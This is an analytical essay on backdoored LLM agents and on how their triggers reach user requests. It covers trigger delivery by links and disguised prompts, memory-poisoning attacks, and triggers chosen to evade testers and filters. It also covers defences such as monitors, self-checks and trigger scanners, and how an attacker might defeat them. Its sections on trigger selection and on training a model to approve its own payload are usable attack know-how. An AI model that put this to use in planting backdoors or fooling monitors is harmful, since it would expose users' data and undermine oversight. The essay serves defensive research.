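These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The count may also be too low, since it would miss buttons on web pages that no email linked to. Still, putting words into strangers' requests is evidently easy enough for ordinary marketing departments to try.

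A prefilled link lets the attacker write the whole request, including the trigger, as in an active attack. Such links are the best-documented channel, but they may not reach the agents most likely to contain the backdoor. The links that Microsoft describes open well-known hosted assistants such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, while someone who has published a poisoned open model needs to reach people who run that model in their own software. That software may not accept requests through links at all.

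There is less evidence for the other channels. Microsoft warns that attackers can trick people into pasting prompts and that third-party tools may insert their own instructions, but it gives no figures for either. An extension that added the trigger to every request would be very reliable, although the victim would not be the one entering it. But software with that much access could often steal the conversation without a backdoor.

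Harmless software can also supply a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the agent's standing instructions include the user's location, and some of the backdoors fire when the user is in a particular city, such as Reykjavik. Those instructions are separate from the user's request, but a template that added the user's location to each request could put the same trigger there. An attacker might then set off the backdoor by inviting the victim to a conference in that city.

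### A prompt that nobody can read

*Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens after someone copies a malicious prompt. In its imagined scenario, a job applicant finds a prompt online that promises to polish her cover letter. The prompt is a jumble of symbols and word fragments from several languages. She tries it, gets what looks like an empty reply, and moves on to another prompt. But the agent has picked out her personal details and put them in the web address of an invisible image. When her browser fetches the image, the details go to the attacker's server.

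The researchers found such prompts by automated search on open models and tried them on commercial products. On LeChat, Mistral's assistant, a prompt designed to steal keywords from the conversation produced a working tool call in 84.7% of 98 conversations. On the Chinese assistant ChatGLM, another prompt did so in 99.0%. When a prompt targeted personal details, about 80% of the items LeChat sent out were genuine. Willison (2024) noted that Mistral had since patched LeChat by restricting the images it could display, so the LeChat results describe an old version.

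Software entered all the prompts in these tests, so the success rates apply only once the prompt is in the request and don't measure how many people would put it there. Fu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could post the prompt on a marketplace with a false description, or dare people on social media to try it. Both seem plausible, but many people would probably hesitate to enter a page of gibberish along with a private letter.

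The gibberish mainly hides the instruction. Anyone who read a plain-English version of the keyword-stealing prompt would see that it sends information to an unfamiliar website. On the open version of Mistral's model, the plain version produced a working call 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the unreadable one. On GLM-4, the model family behind ChatGLM, the plain versions worked much less well.

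### What changes when the model has a backdoor

A trigger phrase doesn't need such a disguise, because it contains no instruction. The attacker could give Alice a sensible, well-written prompt for polishing cover letters that includes the phrase. She could read every word and find nothing wrong.

A backdoor like BadAgent's could steal Alice's details and still improve her letter, so she might use the prompt again or recommend it to friends. People can also share a short phrase in ways they couldn't share a long jumble of symbols, such as over the telephone.

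Microsoft advises people to check prompts for words such as "remember", "always" and "from now on", and gives companies search queries that look for similar words in links. These checks can catch the promotional prompts because those prompts have to tell the assistant what to do. An ordinary trigger phrase would pass both checks unless it contained one of those words.

### The victim must also be running the backdoored agent

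The phrase does nothing in an agent without the backdoor. Let $B$ mean that the recipient of the attacker's message uses the backdoored agent, and $E$ that they enter the trigger into it. The chance that the payload fires is then

$$P(\text{payload}) = P(B) \times P(E \mid B) \times \text{ASR}$$

where $P(E \mid B)$ is the probability that someone who uses the backdoored agent enters the trigger. To take invented figures, suppose that the attacker sends a message to 10,000 people. One in 100 uses the backdoored agent, 5% of those users paste the message into it, and the backdoor fires on 90% of triggered requests. The expected number of successes is

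$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5$$

If the other recipients are equally likely to paste the message into an agent, about 495 of them will do so and get ordinary help. They will have no reason to complain, so few people will notice the attacker's failures.

An unreadable prompt like those of Fu and colleagues could work on more people's agents than the backdoor could, but a smaller share of those people would enter it. Suppose that 10% of the same 10,000 people use a vulnerable product, only 1% of those are willing to enter gibberish, and the prompt works 80% of the time. The expected number of successes is $10{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.80 = 8$. Under slightly different assumptions, the backdoor would have more expected successes than the unreadable prompt.

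The attacker can raise the expected number by posting the message where more readers run the poisoned model. If they post it on a forum for the model's users, and 600 of the 1,000 readers run the model, the expected number rises to $600 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 27$. An attacker who publishes the model can also put the trigger in the documentation's suggested prompts, and nearly everyone who follows those prompts will be running the model.

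Under the same assumptions, each message sent to one known user of the backdoored agent has a 4.5% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five messages succeeds would be about 21%, though a victim who keeps getting odd emails may become suspicious.

The attacker could often use a passive attack instead, in which the agent reads the trigger in an email or web page and the victim doesn't have to enter it. Tricking the user is most useful when the agent reads little outside content, or when the backdoor responds only to triggers in the user's request.

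### Does the research assume control of other people's requests?

Directly altering users' queries is often infeasible in practice, according to *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), which tests attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The benchmark instead has a malicious tool return text disguised as a message from the user.

*From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers, makes the assumption openly. In one attack, the attacker "controls (or influences)" the user's input and adds an instruction to it. These are very different powers. Microsoft's links are evidence that outsiders can influence requests, but the user still has to click, so a test that inserts the attacker's text every time measures what happens after the user has cooperated.

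The most specific dispute concerns the attack in *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which targets agents that look up similar past cases before they act. Such an agent converts the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, retrieves the records with the most similar numbers, and uses them as examples. The attacker adds a few poisoned records to the store and computes a trigger that makes any request containing it resemble those records. The model's weights don't change, so this isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, but the attack also depends on a trigger in the request.

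Their threat model, the statement of what the attacker can do, gives the attacker partial access to the store of records. They argue that this is realistic when an agent relies on an outside service or on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker can also inspect the component that turns text into numbers, although triggers computed for one such component often worked on others. The attacker's main goal is to maximise

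$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_q}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\text{LLM}(q \oplus x_t,\ \mathcal{E}_K) = a_m\big)\Big]$$

This expression is the attack success rate, where $q$ is an ordinary request drawn from the usual distribution $\pi_q$, $q \oplus x_t$ is that request with the trigger $x_t$ inserted, $\mathcal{E}_K$ is the set of $K$ records that the agent retrieves for the triggered request, and $a_m$ is the malicious action. The threat model doesn't specify who inserts the trigger.

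Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, list this work among attacks that rely on strong assumptions. They write that attackers often have no privileged access to an agent's memory or to other users' queries. One of them, Zhen Xiang, also co-wrote the work they criticize.

The criticism that the earlier attack needs access to the memory is correct, although Chen and colleagues claim only partial access and give a reason for it. The criticism about queries is less fair, because the earlier threat model never states that assumption. An attacker who was also a user of the agent could type the trigger without changing anyone else's request.

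But it is hard to see how anyone but the attacker would enter these triggers. One trigger for an agent that handles medical records is "mitchell stadiums", which no doctor would write in a question about a patient. In the driving experiment, the trigger makes the car stop suddenly, and an attacker who typed it would presumably be in the car at the time.

On average, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of Chen and colleagues' triggered tests, and 62.6% of the tests ended in the harmful outcome. The second figure probably overstates the effect of the poisoned records. In one test of a question-answering agent running Llama 3, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 58.4% of cases and followed the planted reasoning in 22.5% of those, or about 13% of all cases. Yet 72.3% of all cases counted as harmful, because harm in this test meant a wrong or unhelpful answer. The same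 agent answered more than half the questions incorrectly without any attack, so ordinary mistakes probably explain a lot of the gap, though partly poisoned sets of records may explain some of it.

Another of their tests suggests what might happen if a victim copied the trigger inaccurately. Rewording the trigger reduced the driving agent's rate of harmful outcomes from 56.8% to 49.7%, and adding three random letters reduced it to 45.0%. But in that attack the agent retrieves records by similarity of meaning, so a backdoor trained into a model's weights may not work with the same mistakes.

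### Choosing words that the victim already uses

Dong and colleagues designed an attack, MINJA, to avoid both assumptions. The attacker is an ordinary user who shares the agent's memory with the victim. The attacker asks the agent misleading questions to make it store false reasoning about a particular term, such as one patient's identification number. When the victim later asks about that number, the agent retrieves the false reasoning and looks up a different patient.

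In tests on six combinations of agent, model and dataset, an average of 98.2% of attempts to store a false record succeeded. The victim's later queries produced the planted reasoning 76.8% of the time, with averages for the six combinations ranging from 57.0% to 98.9%. Unrelated queries from other users can weaken the attack. On one set of hospital records, increasing these queries from 25 to 100 reduced the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%.

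MINJA doesn't need to alter the victim's query because it targets a term that the victim will write anyway. A backdoor set off by ordinary users gets its trigger entered in the same way. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a study of backdoors in the files that format a conversation for a model, likewise calls for triggers that the targeted users are likely to write without the attacker's influence.

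MINJA instead assumes that users share one memory, which is also a strong assumption. Dong and colleagues say that this design is common in existing agents and mention a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". That setting lets OpenAI train on people's conversations, which is different from placing one user's memories in another user's conversation. They suggest that if memories are separate, the attacker could hijack an account. But someone who had taken over the victim's account could type any request, including one containing a backdoor's trigger.

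The criticism is serious for attacks that need an unusual phrase to appear in someone else's request. It doesn't invalidate the measured success rates, though, because those were measured on requests that already contained the trigger.

### When a user pastes in a document

Suppose a user pastes a supplier's contract into a request for a summary, and the contract contains the trigger. The user has then entered the trigger, even though somebody else wrote it.

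A user who pastes a contract containing the trigger phrase has been tricked if an attacker put the phrase there in the hope that someone would paste it. If the phrase is there by coincidence, this is an innocent activation. The model receives the same text in both cases, so its behaviour can't show which of the two happened.

If the user instead gives the agent the contract's filename and asks it to open the file, the agent receives the text as an observation, and a backdoor trained to respond to requests may not activate. Some harnesses copy an attachment's text into the user's message, while others leave the agent to open the attachment with a tool, and the user may not know which happens.

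### When one agent writes another agent's request

In some systems, a coordinating agent divides up a job and writes instructions for other agents, which receive them as requests. If the instructions contain the trigger, the coordinator counts as its supplier, even if the coordinator runs on a clean model and the words first came from a person or document. When an agent reports back, the coordinator receives the report as an observation.

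The same words can therefore be an observation for one agent and part of a request for the next. In Matsuoka's scenario of the dormant company agents, the trigger arrives in a routine email about a technical problem, which the agents retrieve automatically. Some agents can only draft text, while others can run commands or use cloud accounts. An agent without dangerous permissions could still pass the trigger to an agent with them. An investigator who looked only at the last agent's request would see that another agent wrote it, even though the attacker started the chain.

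The trigger must still be in the text that reaches the backdoored agent. A coordinator that summarises the email may drop a fixed phrase such as "you know" but would probably keep a topic such as sneakers.

Matsuoka also works out when a compromise would keep spreading between agents, using invented figures. Each compromised agent in a well-connected group compromises, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. Each compromised agent in the isolated group compromises 0.55 in the connected group and 0.45 in its own. In matrix form,

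$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(B) = \frac{1.20 + \sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.09$$

where $\rho(B)$, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which the number of newly compromised agents eventually grows in each round. Within either group alone the spread would die out, because each agent compromises fewer than one other. Together the groups keep reinfecting each other, and the number grows by about 9% a round. In a second invented example, with tighter controls on messages and shared files, the factor falls to 0.38 and the spread soon stops.

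Matsuoka counts agents that acquire a lasting malicious rule. If all the agents ran the same backdoored model, they would already have the rule and only the phrase would need to spread, so the same arithmetic could describe the spread of activations. The agents would have to repeat the phrase in their messages to one another, either because the payload made them or because their ordinary work involved forwarding text that contained it.

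## Which phrases suit an attacker, and what do they risk revealing?

The best trigger phrase depends on who will enter it. An attacker who plans to type it as a user wants a phrase that nobody else writes. If the attacker is relying on ordinary users to enter it, the phrase should be one they write often. An attacker who tricks a victim into pasting it needs a phrase rare enough that other people won't set off the backdoor first, but normal enough that the victim won't be suspicious.

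"Quartz ledger:" would suit an attacker who types the trigger. Hardly anyone would write those words by chance, and Khilar points out that a tester would have to guess them, because nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour hints at them. "Sneakers" suits an attacker who waits for shoppers to type the word. For an attacker who tricks a victim into typing the trigger, the closest advice comes from *BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in text-processing models. *BadNL* recommends triggers that overlap little with clean data but avoid uncommon words, which a person might notice. An unusual combination of everyday words can meet both conditions.

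### The trouble with "you know"

BadAgent's "you know" is a poor choice for an attacker who types the trigger, because other people often use the phrase too, although *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* describes BadAgent's trigger as rare. If one request in 2,000 contained it and the agent handled 10,000 requests a day, then at the success rates Wang and colleagues measured, the agent would run hostile code four or five times a day for users who had typed the phrase by chance. The company might well find the backdoor before the attacker used it.

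The printed trigger therefore doesn't fit the attack scenario. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which needed only some phrase to show that the training method works.

It is also unclear what the model learned to respond to. In the printed examples, the two words come after the question, but a user might include them in the question itself, as in "Do you know how many files are in /etc?" If the payload fires here, it is an innocent activation if the trigger is the two words anywhere in the request, but a false activation if the trigger is the two words added at the end. Wang and colleagues report no tests of such near misses, so how their models would respond is unknown.

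Innocent activation depends on how often people write the phrase, and training cannot prevent it. It exposes an attacker who wanted to be the only one using the trigger, but an attacker who relies on ordinary users wants it to happen. False activation happens when a model has learned the rule imprecisely, and it can expose either kind of attacker.

### When part of the trigger is enough

Most tests for false activation use requests unrelated to the trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, using text that contained part of the trigger. Their classifiers, built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, labelled reviews as positive or negative and social media posts as toxic or harmless.

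One of their triggers was a sentence saying that the reviewer had watched the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. Few reviewers would write the whole sentence, but many might write part of it. The table shows the share of film reviews that the backdoored model put in the attacker's chosen category after the researchers inserted each piece of text.

| Inserted text | Backdoored model | Clean model |
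|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| Only the part about friends | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| Only the part about last weekend | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| Only the part about a nearby cinema | 39.6% | 5.8% |

A reviewer who mentioned seeing a film with friends would set off the backdoor almost as reliably as the attacker. The researchers found that the model gave most weight to the words in the trigger sentence and little to the rest of the review. They suggest that the backdoor fires once enough of the sentence's words appear.

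They turned this into a measure called the false-triggered rate:

$$\text{FTR}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset T}\big[\text{ASR}(S)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the full trigger and $S$ is a fragment of it that people might write. The false-triggered rate is the average attack success rate of these fragments, each tested as though it were the trigger. The researchers used five fragments per trigger. Across five datasets, sentence triggers had false-triggered rates of 55% to 99%.

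The false-triggered rate (FTR) differs from the false activation rate used so far, which is an average over all requests without the trigger. If a share $h$ of ordinary requests contains a fragment, fragments add $h \times \text{FTR}$ to the false activation rate. With an assumed $h$ of 1% and an FTR of 64%, fragments would cause 6,400 unwanted firings per million requests. A test on 20 ordinary requests would have an 82% chance of including no fragment, so a clean result would be weak evidence that fragments don't set off the backdoor.

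Rare words avoid the problem but are easier for a filter to find. Yang and colleagues deleted each word of a text in turn and measured how much more predictable the text became to a language model. They then flagged the 10% of words whose removal increased predictability most. This check caught rare-word triggers such as "cf" in 98% to 100% of reviews, but it caught sentence triggers about 1% of the time or less.

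The check may work less well on requests to agents. It marks a tenth of the words in every text, including clean ones, so a filter that deleted the marked words could remove a file name or order number that the agent needs. File names and order numbers are also unpredictable, so a rare trigger could be hidden among them. Similarly, the check caught only about 70% of the rare-word triggers in the toxicity datasets, which contain many odd words of their own.

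The researchers' solution was a trigger made of three ordinary words, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", that must all appear. They trained the model on correctly labelled texts containing only two of the three words, so that it would learn to ignore incomplete sets. The false-triggered rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while the attack success rate stayed above 95%. The false-triggered rate on film reviews was 8.4%, but ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that, because the clean model also mislabelled about 6% of those reviews. The filter caught the three words in less than 7% of cases.

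Later work on larger models also supports combining words. *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors, describes an attack that spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt and says that requiring all of them sharply reduces accidental activation. Zhang and Pei's false activation rates also fell sharply when they used two trigger words instead of one.

Language models, like small classifiers, can have imprecise triggers. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger can draw harmful answers from backdoored language models, and moving the trigger within the prompt makes little difference. None of the agent studies discussed here reports a false-triggered rate, so it is unclear how an agent would respond to only part of its trigger.

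An attacker who relies on ordinary users to trigger the backdoor may not mind if it also fires on similar phrases. If the sneaker backdoor fires when a British customer asks for "trainers", the attacker gains a sale. An attacker who types the exact phrase gains nothing from these extra activations, which only make the backdoor more likely to be discovered.

### A million ordinary requests

A low false activation rate can still produce most of the firings when the trigger is rare. Assume that one ordinary request in 10,000 contains the trigger. Zhang and Pei's two-word and three-word triggers worked 97% of the time on average, and 0.2% is a typical false activation rate for them. In a million requests, the expected number of intended firings is

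$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.97 = 97$$

and the expected number of false activations is

$$999{,}900 \times 0.002 \approx 2{,}000$$

More than 95% of the firings would come from people who never wrote the trigger, because the false activation rate, though tiny, applies to nearly every request, and only 100 requests contain the trigger. Intended firings would outnumber false ones only if the trigger appeared in more than about one request in 500.

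The result depends heavily on the assumed trigger frequency, which Zhang and Pei don't measure. They prepared 50 triggers for each group of users. If one model responded to all 50, and each appeared in one of every 10,000 requests with no two in the same request, intended firings would rise to 4,850. The 0.2% false activation rate is also uncertain, because it represents only ten of their 5,000 general queries.

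False activations can still benefit an attacker who steals data, because each one may leak somebody's details. But they often come from people the attacker had no interest in, and each gives someone another chance to notice the backdoor. Suppose that one activation in 1,000, whether intended or false, leads to the backdoor's discovery. The attacker can then expect about 1,000 activations before being caught, however common the trigger is, but a more common phrase will reach that number sooner. With the mixture above, only about 46 of the 1,000 would be intended.

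In Zhang and Pei's tests, success rates rose with every word added to the trigger, and false activation rates fell until they leveled off at 0.1%. But fewer users will write all the words of a longer trigger, so a five-word trigger could have the best scores in the laboratory and almost no victims. Zhang and Pei chose two or three words to balance reliability and stealth, but they had no data on real requests, so they couldn't account for the number of victims.

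### How many test prompts would expose the phrase?

A company might test a model on ordinary prompts before using it. If a share $f$ of those prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor fires on a share $s$ of the prompts that do, then each prompt has a chance $f \times s$ of setting it off. The chance that none of $n$ independent prompts does so is $(1 - fs)^n$, so the chance that at least one does is

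$$P(\text{exposed}) = 1 - (1 - fs)^n$$

The table uses a success rate of 97% and three assumed frequencies.

| Assumed frequency of the trigger | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A tester needs about 310 prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that appears in one prompt in 100, and about three million for a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million.

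These figures apply only if the tester notices when the payload runs. Someone who read only the final answers would miss a payload like BadAgent's even after triggering it.

False activations, in which the backdoor fires without its trigger phrase, can expose it much sooner than a rare phrase would. If the phrase appears in one in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of including it and setting off the backdoor. Adding a false activation rate of 0.2% raises the chance that the payload fires at least once to 88%. The tester still wouldn't know the phrase, but would have seen the agent misbehave. An attacker who types a secret phrase therefore needs a very low false activation rate as well as a rare phrase. Even if 5,000 queries produce no false activations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, or 600 firings per million requests.

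An attacker who relies on ordinary users needs a phrase that many of them write but that is unlikely to turn up in tests. This is possible if testers and users write about different things. Zhang and Pei search manuals, forum discussions and common questions from the target field for technical terms that are frequent and tend to occur together. The resulting triggers are common among livestreamers, for example, and rare elsewhere.

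Suppose a trigger appears in 1 in 20 requests from streamers but in only 1 in 100,000 general test prompts. A test with 1,000 general prompts would have about a 1% chance of setting off the backdoor, while a test with 100 real requests from streamers would have a 99% chance. The $f$ in the formula is the trigger's frequency in the test prompts, which can be very different from its frequency in use.

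The attacker can also lower the risk by accepting a lower success rate, since the formula depends on $f$ and $s$ only through their product. Krčo and colleagues make this point about their voice-activated backdoor. A single activation is enough to steal money through a bank transfer, so a backdoor that fires only some of the time may be harder to notice and still succeed. An attacker who wants to bias thousands of purchases loses more by accepting a lower success rate, because each missed activation is a lost sale.

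Letting a backdoored model write its own test prompts may not reveal the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model came close to it, and even that text would not have activated the backdoor.

### Broad topics are harder to learn

The choice of phrase also affects how well the backdoor works once someone enters the phrase. In their 2024 agent study, Yang and colleagues widened the trigger from sneakers to many kinds of clothes and shoes, and the success rate fell from 100% to 68%. They attributed the drop to clean examples in the training data.

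The broader version may also have had too few poisoned examples for each kind of goods. Both versions used 50 examples. If the broader version divided them evenly among five kinds of goods, each kind would have had ten, and with ten examples the sneaker backdoor worked only 51% of the time. A rate of 68% would then suggest that learning about boots had helped the model with shoes. The researchers don't report how they divided the examples, so this is only a guess.

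A broader trigger can fire more often overall despite its lower success rate. If one shopping request in 100 mentioned sneakers and one in ten mentioned anything in the broader group, the sneaker trigger would fire 10,000 times per million requests and the broader one 68,000 times. The broader trigger would also be easier to find, because 20 test purchases would have a 76% chance of revealing the payload at least once, compared with 18% for sneakers.

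If an attacker broadened the trigger from sneakers to include other shoes, the sneaker backdoor's false activations on requests for those shoes would count as successes.

### Natural text and random strings

An attacker who wants a phrase that nobody else will write might consider a random string, like a password. Boisvert and colleagues found that such triggers can be hard for a model to learn. They trained a web-browsing agent to send the user's goal to an outside server when a web page contained the trigger. The trigger was either a natural passage about website accessibility or a string of meaningless request and session identifiers. The table gives the attack success rates for two trigger lengths and two poisoning rates.

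| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 25% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Natural text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
| Random string, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random string, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

More poisoned data made the random strings work better as triggers, but with the 100-token string, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 25% also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 21.6% to 11.4%. Length had no consistent effect on either kind of trigger.

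Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. That could also be true of triggers in the user's request, but the difference in difficulty would probably not be the same size. Their triggers were far longer than a phrase like "you know", and the agent had to find them within a web page. Web pages also contain many identifiers, so another string of them may not have stood out, though the experiment didn't test this.

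Short, unnatural triggers have worked well elsewhere. The rare words in the 2021 classifiers had success rates of 96% or more, and "SUDO" worked as a jailbreak trigger at the end of a request. An attacker who types the trigger can therefore use an odd word and expect it to fail far less often than a 100-token random string.

The most precise trigger may also be less likely to survive further training. Yang and colleagues trained some of their 2021 classifiers further on clean data from a different dataset, as a company might do after downloading a model. The sentence triggers still worked at least 96% of the time in all three cases. The three-word triggers, which had far fewer false activations, remained effective in two cases, but their success rate fell to 40% in the third. The researchers attribute this to a large model memorising a fixed sentence more easily than a rule about several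 separate words.

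## What can defenders do, given who supplies the trigger?

A company that has downloaded a model can fine-tune it on clean data to try to remove any backdoor, but this has barely worked on agents. Wang and colleagues backdoored their three models, then trained each one further on clean examples. On the operating-system task, the attack success rate was 95% or 100% before this training and 90% to 100% afterward. It made no clear difference whether the defender knew which layers the attacker had changed.

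The rate changed in only two of the six runs, apparently by one test case each, and in one of those it went up. But the clean training set was small. It was three tenths of the data, which is about 60 examples if 20 test cases were a tenth.

Training on more general data did little better. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, a database agent deleted rows from a table whenever a request contained the word "update". After three training passes through 3,000 ordinary conversations, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time.

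### Why clean training can miss the rule

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. In the notation used earlier, $T(q) = 1$ means that the request $q$ contains the trigger. The error on a clean dataset $D$ is then

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(q,s,a)\sim D}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid q, s)\big], \qquad T(q) = 0 \text{ for every } q \text{ in } D$$

The error that clean training reduces depends only on what the model does when the trigger is absent. A well-made backdoored model already behaves normally without the trigger, so training has little to correct. Clean training can still damage the backdoor by accident, because the model uses the same weights whether or not the trigger is present.

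Research on the internal workings of backdoored models makes this more plausible. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines text models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It finds that separate internal features, or patterns of activity, detect the trigger and keep track of the new language. If agent backdoors work similarly, requests without the trigger don't activate the detection features, so clean training is unlikely to change them much.

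The argument fails if the clean data contains the trigger. A shop's records of customers who asked for sneakers and got other brands would contradict the Adidas rule, as clean examples apparently did with Yang and colleagues' broader clothing trigger. Clean training should therefore work better against a phrase that ordinary users write than against a secret one that only an attacker types. Neither fine-tuning experiment tested this. The database agent's clean data was general conversation, which would seldom include examples of an agent updating a table properly.

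Wang and colleagues suggest distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the old one's answers, but they didn't test it. A secret phrase would rarely appear in the requests used for distillation, so the new model would have little chance to learn the rule. But if some of those requests were for sneakers, the new model would learn to buy Adidas, as the old one does.

Other removal methods have had mixed results. In the same study as the database agent, deleting the 20% of weights closest to zero still left attack success rates of 69% to 99%. Matsuoka reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it. This improved removal in the models tested, and defenders didn't need to know the trigger.

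### Looking for unusual internal activity

If a company can't remove a backdoor, it might still notice when one fires. Yang and colleagues tried this on their sneaker agent with DAN, an existing detector for backdoors in text classifiers. DAN represents the model's internal activity during a thought as a list of numbers, $h$, and measures how far this is from normal. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

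$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activity in clean runs, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers usually vary together. A deviation counts for more if clean runs rarely vary in that direction.

The researchers measured DAN's performance by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen triggered run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. DAN scored 74% when it had to consider all the agent's thoughts, and 81% to 82% when the researchers specified which thought came right after the trigger.

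The other measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of triggered runs that the detector lets through. It depends on the detector's rejection threshold, which the researchers set to reject 5% of clean runs. At that setting, DAN accepted 95% or 96% of triggered runs when it checked every thought, and 83% to 91% when it was given the location to check.

A detector that flagged 5% of runs at random would also accept 95% of the triggered ones. So without information about where to look, DAN did no better than chance at this threshold, despite its AUROC of 74%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would reject too many clean runs for a company to use.

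Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that a defender knows when the trigger appears. This matters less when the trigger is in the request, because the defender can always check the agent's first thought, where the Adidas backdoor acts. A payload that takes effect several steps later would escape this check. Yang and colleagues think DAN is weak because the attacker's target is a short phrase within a long thought.

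Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have done much better elsewhere. Matsuoka cites an AUROC above 99% for detecting when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. He warns, however, that the result may not hold for other model families or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade a known detector.

### Comparing the request with the agent's behaviour

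Defenders can also look for actions that the user never asked for. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* introduces ReAgent, a defence that uses the suspect model to check itself. At each step, the model checks whether the agent's action matches the thought before it. When the task is over, the model infers the user's request from all the thoughts and compares it with the actual request.

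An attacker then can't avoid a mismatch. If the agent's thoughts don't mention the payload, the action won't match them. If they do mention it, the inferred request will include something the user never asked for.

The researchers tested ReAgent with three triggers in the request, on agents built from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The table gives the ranges across the three models and across payloads with and without matching thoughts.

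| Task and trigger | Payload | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system, ".txt" | Deletes text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database, "update" | Deletes rows | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping, "sneaker" | Buys Adidas | 10–48% | 12–24% |

On the operating-system task, GPT-4o missed 12% of attacks and had a false alarm rate of 6%. Both results are much better than DAN's, although the two studies tested different agents and attacks. In one comparison, having the model explain its verdicts cut false alarms from 38% to 6%.

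False alarms would still be a burden in daily use. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them set off the backdoor, and the check catches 70% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. The company would get about 500 false alarms and 7 real ones each day.

The timing is a more serious problem. The comparison with the user's request is the better of the two checks at catching payloads that the agent's thoughts openly mention, but it happens only after the task ends, when the files are already gone. Catching the attack would still let the company know to stop using the model.

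ReAgent also relies on the backdoored model to make the comparison accurately. The tested attacks changed how the agent did its task, but none trained the model to approve its own payload. An attacker could try to train that as well, because the model reads the request, including the trigger, when it makes the comparison.

The researchers say that ReAgent struggles when the payload fits the request, as with the sneaker backdoor. ReAgent still caught 52% to 90% of those attacks, presumably because "Adidas" appeared in the inferred request but not in the user's actual request. The shopping task also had the most false alarms.

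### Checking each tool call before it runs

A separate monitor can stop a payload if it examines each tool call before the harness executes it. *SilentCall* tests a two-stage monitor. A small classifier, trained on a general collection of tool calls, screens every call in about 4 milliseconds. If the classifier rates a call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

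With the recommended settings, the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The trigger in this experiment was the date, but the monitor checks the call, so its accuracy should depend less on the trigger's location than on the payload. All the malicious calls were the same upload command, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others.

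A false-alarm rate of 1.73% per call also adds up over a task. If errors were independent, a task with 20 legitimate calls would have a $1 - 0.9827^{20} \approx 29\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. The classifier alone would raise far more false alarms, since it flagged 16% of legitimate calls.

### Recovering the trigger from the model

Defenders would do better to find the backdoor before anyone uses the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or payload. The scanner works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

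The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with their triggers. The scanner collects fragments that recur and puts them in front of ordinary questions. It then looks for signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it tries the ten best candidates on more questions to see whether any sharply changes the model's behaviour.

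The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. One of those triggers worked even though it looked nothing like the original phrase.

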